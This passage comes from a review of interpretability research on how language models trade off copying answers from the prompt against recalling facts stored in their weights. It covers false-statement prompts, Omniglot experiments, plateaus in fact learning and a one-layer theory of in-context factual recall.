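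The reproduction also found that more than half of the original prompts for GPT-2 Small concerned vehicles or computing, where product names often contain the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007" and "Honda Aviator". A model can copy "Microsoft" from such a prompt without recalling anything. Strengthening the suppressing heads made the true answer more common than the false one only in these two categories and in one for internet and telecoms. The 50% success rate therefore overstates how well the method would work on facts the model has to recall.

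Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capital-city experiment and added five other relations, such as an athlete's sport and a book's author. Larger models again relied more on memory overall. The effect of a country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models but absent in Qwen3 14B and 32B, possibly because models trained on much more text store facts about even rarely mentioned countries well.

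A model may also give the false answer because it has no memory of the correct one. GPT-2 models and Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the tested books' authors correctly, even without a false statement in the prompt. In those cases, a false answer doesn't show whether copying or recall is stronger.

The wording of the question had an especially large effect. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B favoured the true capital after a false statement.

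| How the prompt asked for the capital | True capital favoured |
|---|---|
| "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" | 0% |
| "The capital of Poland is" | 71% |
| "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | 95% |

Literal copying alone can't easily explain this. The second version repeats the false sentence word for word, which gives an induction head an exact match, yet Qwen3 mostly favours the true capital. In GPT-2 Small, repeating the sentence made the false answer much more likely. The outcome in Qwen3 must depend on more than how well the prompt supports induction.

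Other changes to the prompt also had inconsistent effects. In Pythia 2.8B, adding about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%, but the same text made false answers less common in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. However, a longer passage that supported the false claim made false answers more common in all 31 models.

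*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single source in the prompt at least 94% of the time, even when their confidence in a different answer was high. It also cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which an irrelevant passage often stopped models from giving an answer they had previously got right. Those passages contained no competing answer to copy, so context can also interfere with recall in other ways.

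These results make it risky to label a head as a memory head or a context head from one type of prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), cited by Fouilhé and colleagues, found that heads could switch between the two roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict.

### Reading a label or memorising it

Competition during training is easiest to study in a task that a model can solve either by copying from context or by recalling from weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) designed one using Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. In the version that Kapl and colleagues used, each sequence contains eight labeled images, followed by one more image whose label the model must predict.

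Every character keeps the same label throughout training, and the character in the final image always appears among the eight examples. The model can therefore find the matching example and copy its label, or it can memorise which label belongs to each character. Both strategies give the right answer in training, so researchers need separate tests to distinguish them:

- **In-context learning:** the characters are new and their labels change from one sequence to the next, so only the examples can help.
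- **In-weights learning:** the character is familiar but missing from the examples, so only memory can help.

In-context accuracy rises early in training, then gradually falls as in-weights accuracy improves. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) first described this decline, and Kapl and colleagues observed it again. Once the model has memorised the labels, it gains little from reading them in the context, which may explain why in-context learning stops improving. But for in-context accuracy to fall, further training must also change weights that the in-context strategy uses.

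Kapl and colleagues compared four models of the same width. Two were ordinary ("dense") models, one with four layers and one with 12. The third applied the same four layers three times, and the fourth grew from four layers to 12 during training.

The looped and grown models kept more in-context accuracy than the dense 12-layer model but had lower in-weights accuracy. The grown model did about as well as the dense four-layer model on both tests, so its balance between the two strategies may come from having started shallow. The looped model memorised less than the grown one, even though it has as many distinct layers as the four-layer model. Having fewer weights therefore can't fully explain its weaker memory.

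A second experiment changed the labels in every sequence so that the models could not memorise them. All four models then reached almost 100% accuracy, but the dense 12-layer model learned the task later than the others. So it can learn from context as well as the others when it cannot memorise.

Kapl and colleagues suggest that duplicating or repeating layers that already use context makes the use of context harder to displace. They did not identify which heads or MLPs were responsible in the Omniglot models. The results show that two ways of solving a task compete, but they do not directly show that induction heads compete with MLP memories.

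Language models showed a related trade-off. The grown model with 3 billion parameters was worse than the dense model at predicting the first tokens of a text, which depends mostly on the weights because there is little context. It matched the dense model at around the 1,000th token and did better after that.

### Attention circuits form before facts

A model may need certain attention circuits before it can store facts efficiently, so attention doesn't only compete with stored facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies similar to those of Allen-Zhu and Li, with one sentence for each attribute. The model had to predict the attributes in new wordings, so memorising whole sentences wasn't enough.

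Learning had three phases:

1. The model learned how common each value was, such as how many people were born in each city.
2. Its performance stopped improving, at the level of an ideal model that knew these frequencies but nothing about any individual.
3. It began to link individuals to their own attributes.

The length of the plateau in the second phase was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the model spends this time learning to attend to the person's name when it predicts an attribute. Until it learns this, the error signal from a wrong birthplace mostly reaches irrelevant words, so the layers that process the name can't learn the fact efficiently.

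They tested this by saving a model's attention patterns at different points in training and using them in new models trained from scratch. Patterns from later in the plateau generally made learning faster, and with patterns from after the plateau, the new models had no plateau. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than untrained ones. That early, the model was attending to the words that identify the type of attribute, which help it predict common values but not facts about a person.

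This experiment replaced all the attention patterns at once, so it doesn't isolate one circuit. But attention from the attribute to the name also grew steadily during the plateau, as the explanation predicts. Another circuit, which gathers the parts of a name at its last token, formed within a few hundred steps.

Having a few people appear often in the training data can shorten the plateau, because the model can build the attention circuit from their biographies and then use it for everyone else. However, it then learns the facts about rare people more slowly, so the best balance between frequent and rare people changes over training.

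The experiment shows that moving information between tokens can be a precondition for learning facts, even when the facts end up in MLP weights. It doesn't show that induction heads must form before a model can store facts, because the circuits that formed during the plateau were for recall, not induction.

In large language models, induction heads probably also form before the models learn most facts. The heads form in a phase change early in training, when rare facts have appeared only a few times, and the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained stored more when they saw each fact more often. A large model could still learn some very common facts before the heads form.

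### When context selects a stored fact

Some prompts require a model to combine information from the context with facts stored in its weights. In "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", the examples show that the question is about nationality, but the answer, Poland, has to come from the weights.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* analyses a simplified version of this task. Its model has one attention head followed by an MLP that the researchers built to store every fact. Given any two of a subject, a relation and an answer, this MLP returns the third. The model works in two steps:

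1. It reads the examples and outputs the relation.
2. It combines the relation with the new subject, and the MLP supplies the answer.

Fine-tuning changes only the attention, which has to learn how much weight to give each position. This is difficult because attention adds the tokens together and loses the information about which answer belongs to which subject. For example, if another relation links Einstein to England and Newton to Germany, and all four tokens have equal weight, the MLP can't distinguish the two relations.

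Call the weights on Einstein, Germany, Newton and England v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄. The right relation's lead over the swapped one is proportional to

(v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄)

| Weights on Einstein, Germany, Newton, England | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | −0.09 | Swapped relation leads |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.09 | Right relation leads |

The solution is to give both tokens in a pair the same weight, but to weight one pair more than the other. In the simplest case, with three subjects, the paper proves that training finds this pattern. The model first approaches the tie, where it ignores the new subject but favors neither relation. A small random change to the weights then breaks the symmetry, and gradient descent moves the model to the solution.

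The number of training sequences needed to learn to use the memory grows far more slowly than the number of stored facts, and eight sequences were often enough in the experiments. The same attention pattern appeared when the MLP had learned its facts in training.

Unlike an induction head, the head in this mechanism doesn't search for an earlier copy of the current token, and the answer doesn't have to appear in the prompt. In large language models, function-vector heads may do something similar to the first step, since their output encodes the task the examples demonstrate. The paper doesn't test this.

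The theory is also limited to a one-layer model and two examples, and the model has to be given the correct relation as an intermediate step during training. Without that step, it can't get more than a third of the answers right. The researchers also fixed the memory in advance, so the facts are in place before attention learns to use them, the reverse of the order in the biography experiments. Because they imposed this order, the theory doesn't predict which comes first when a language model learns both together.
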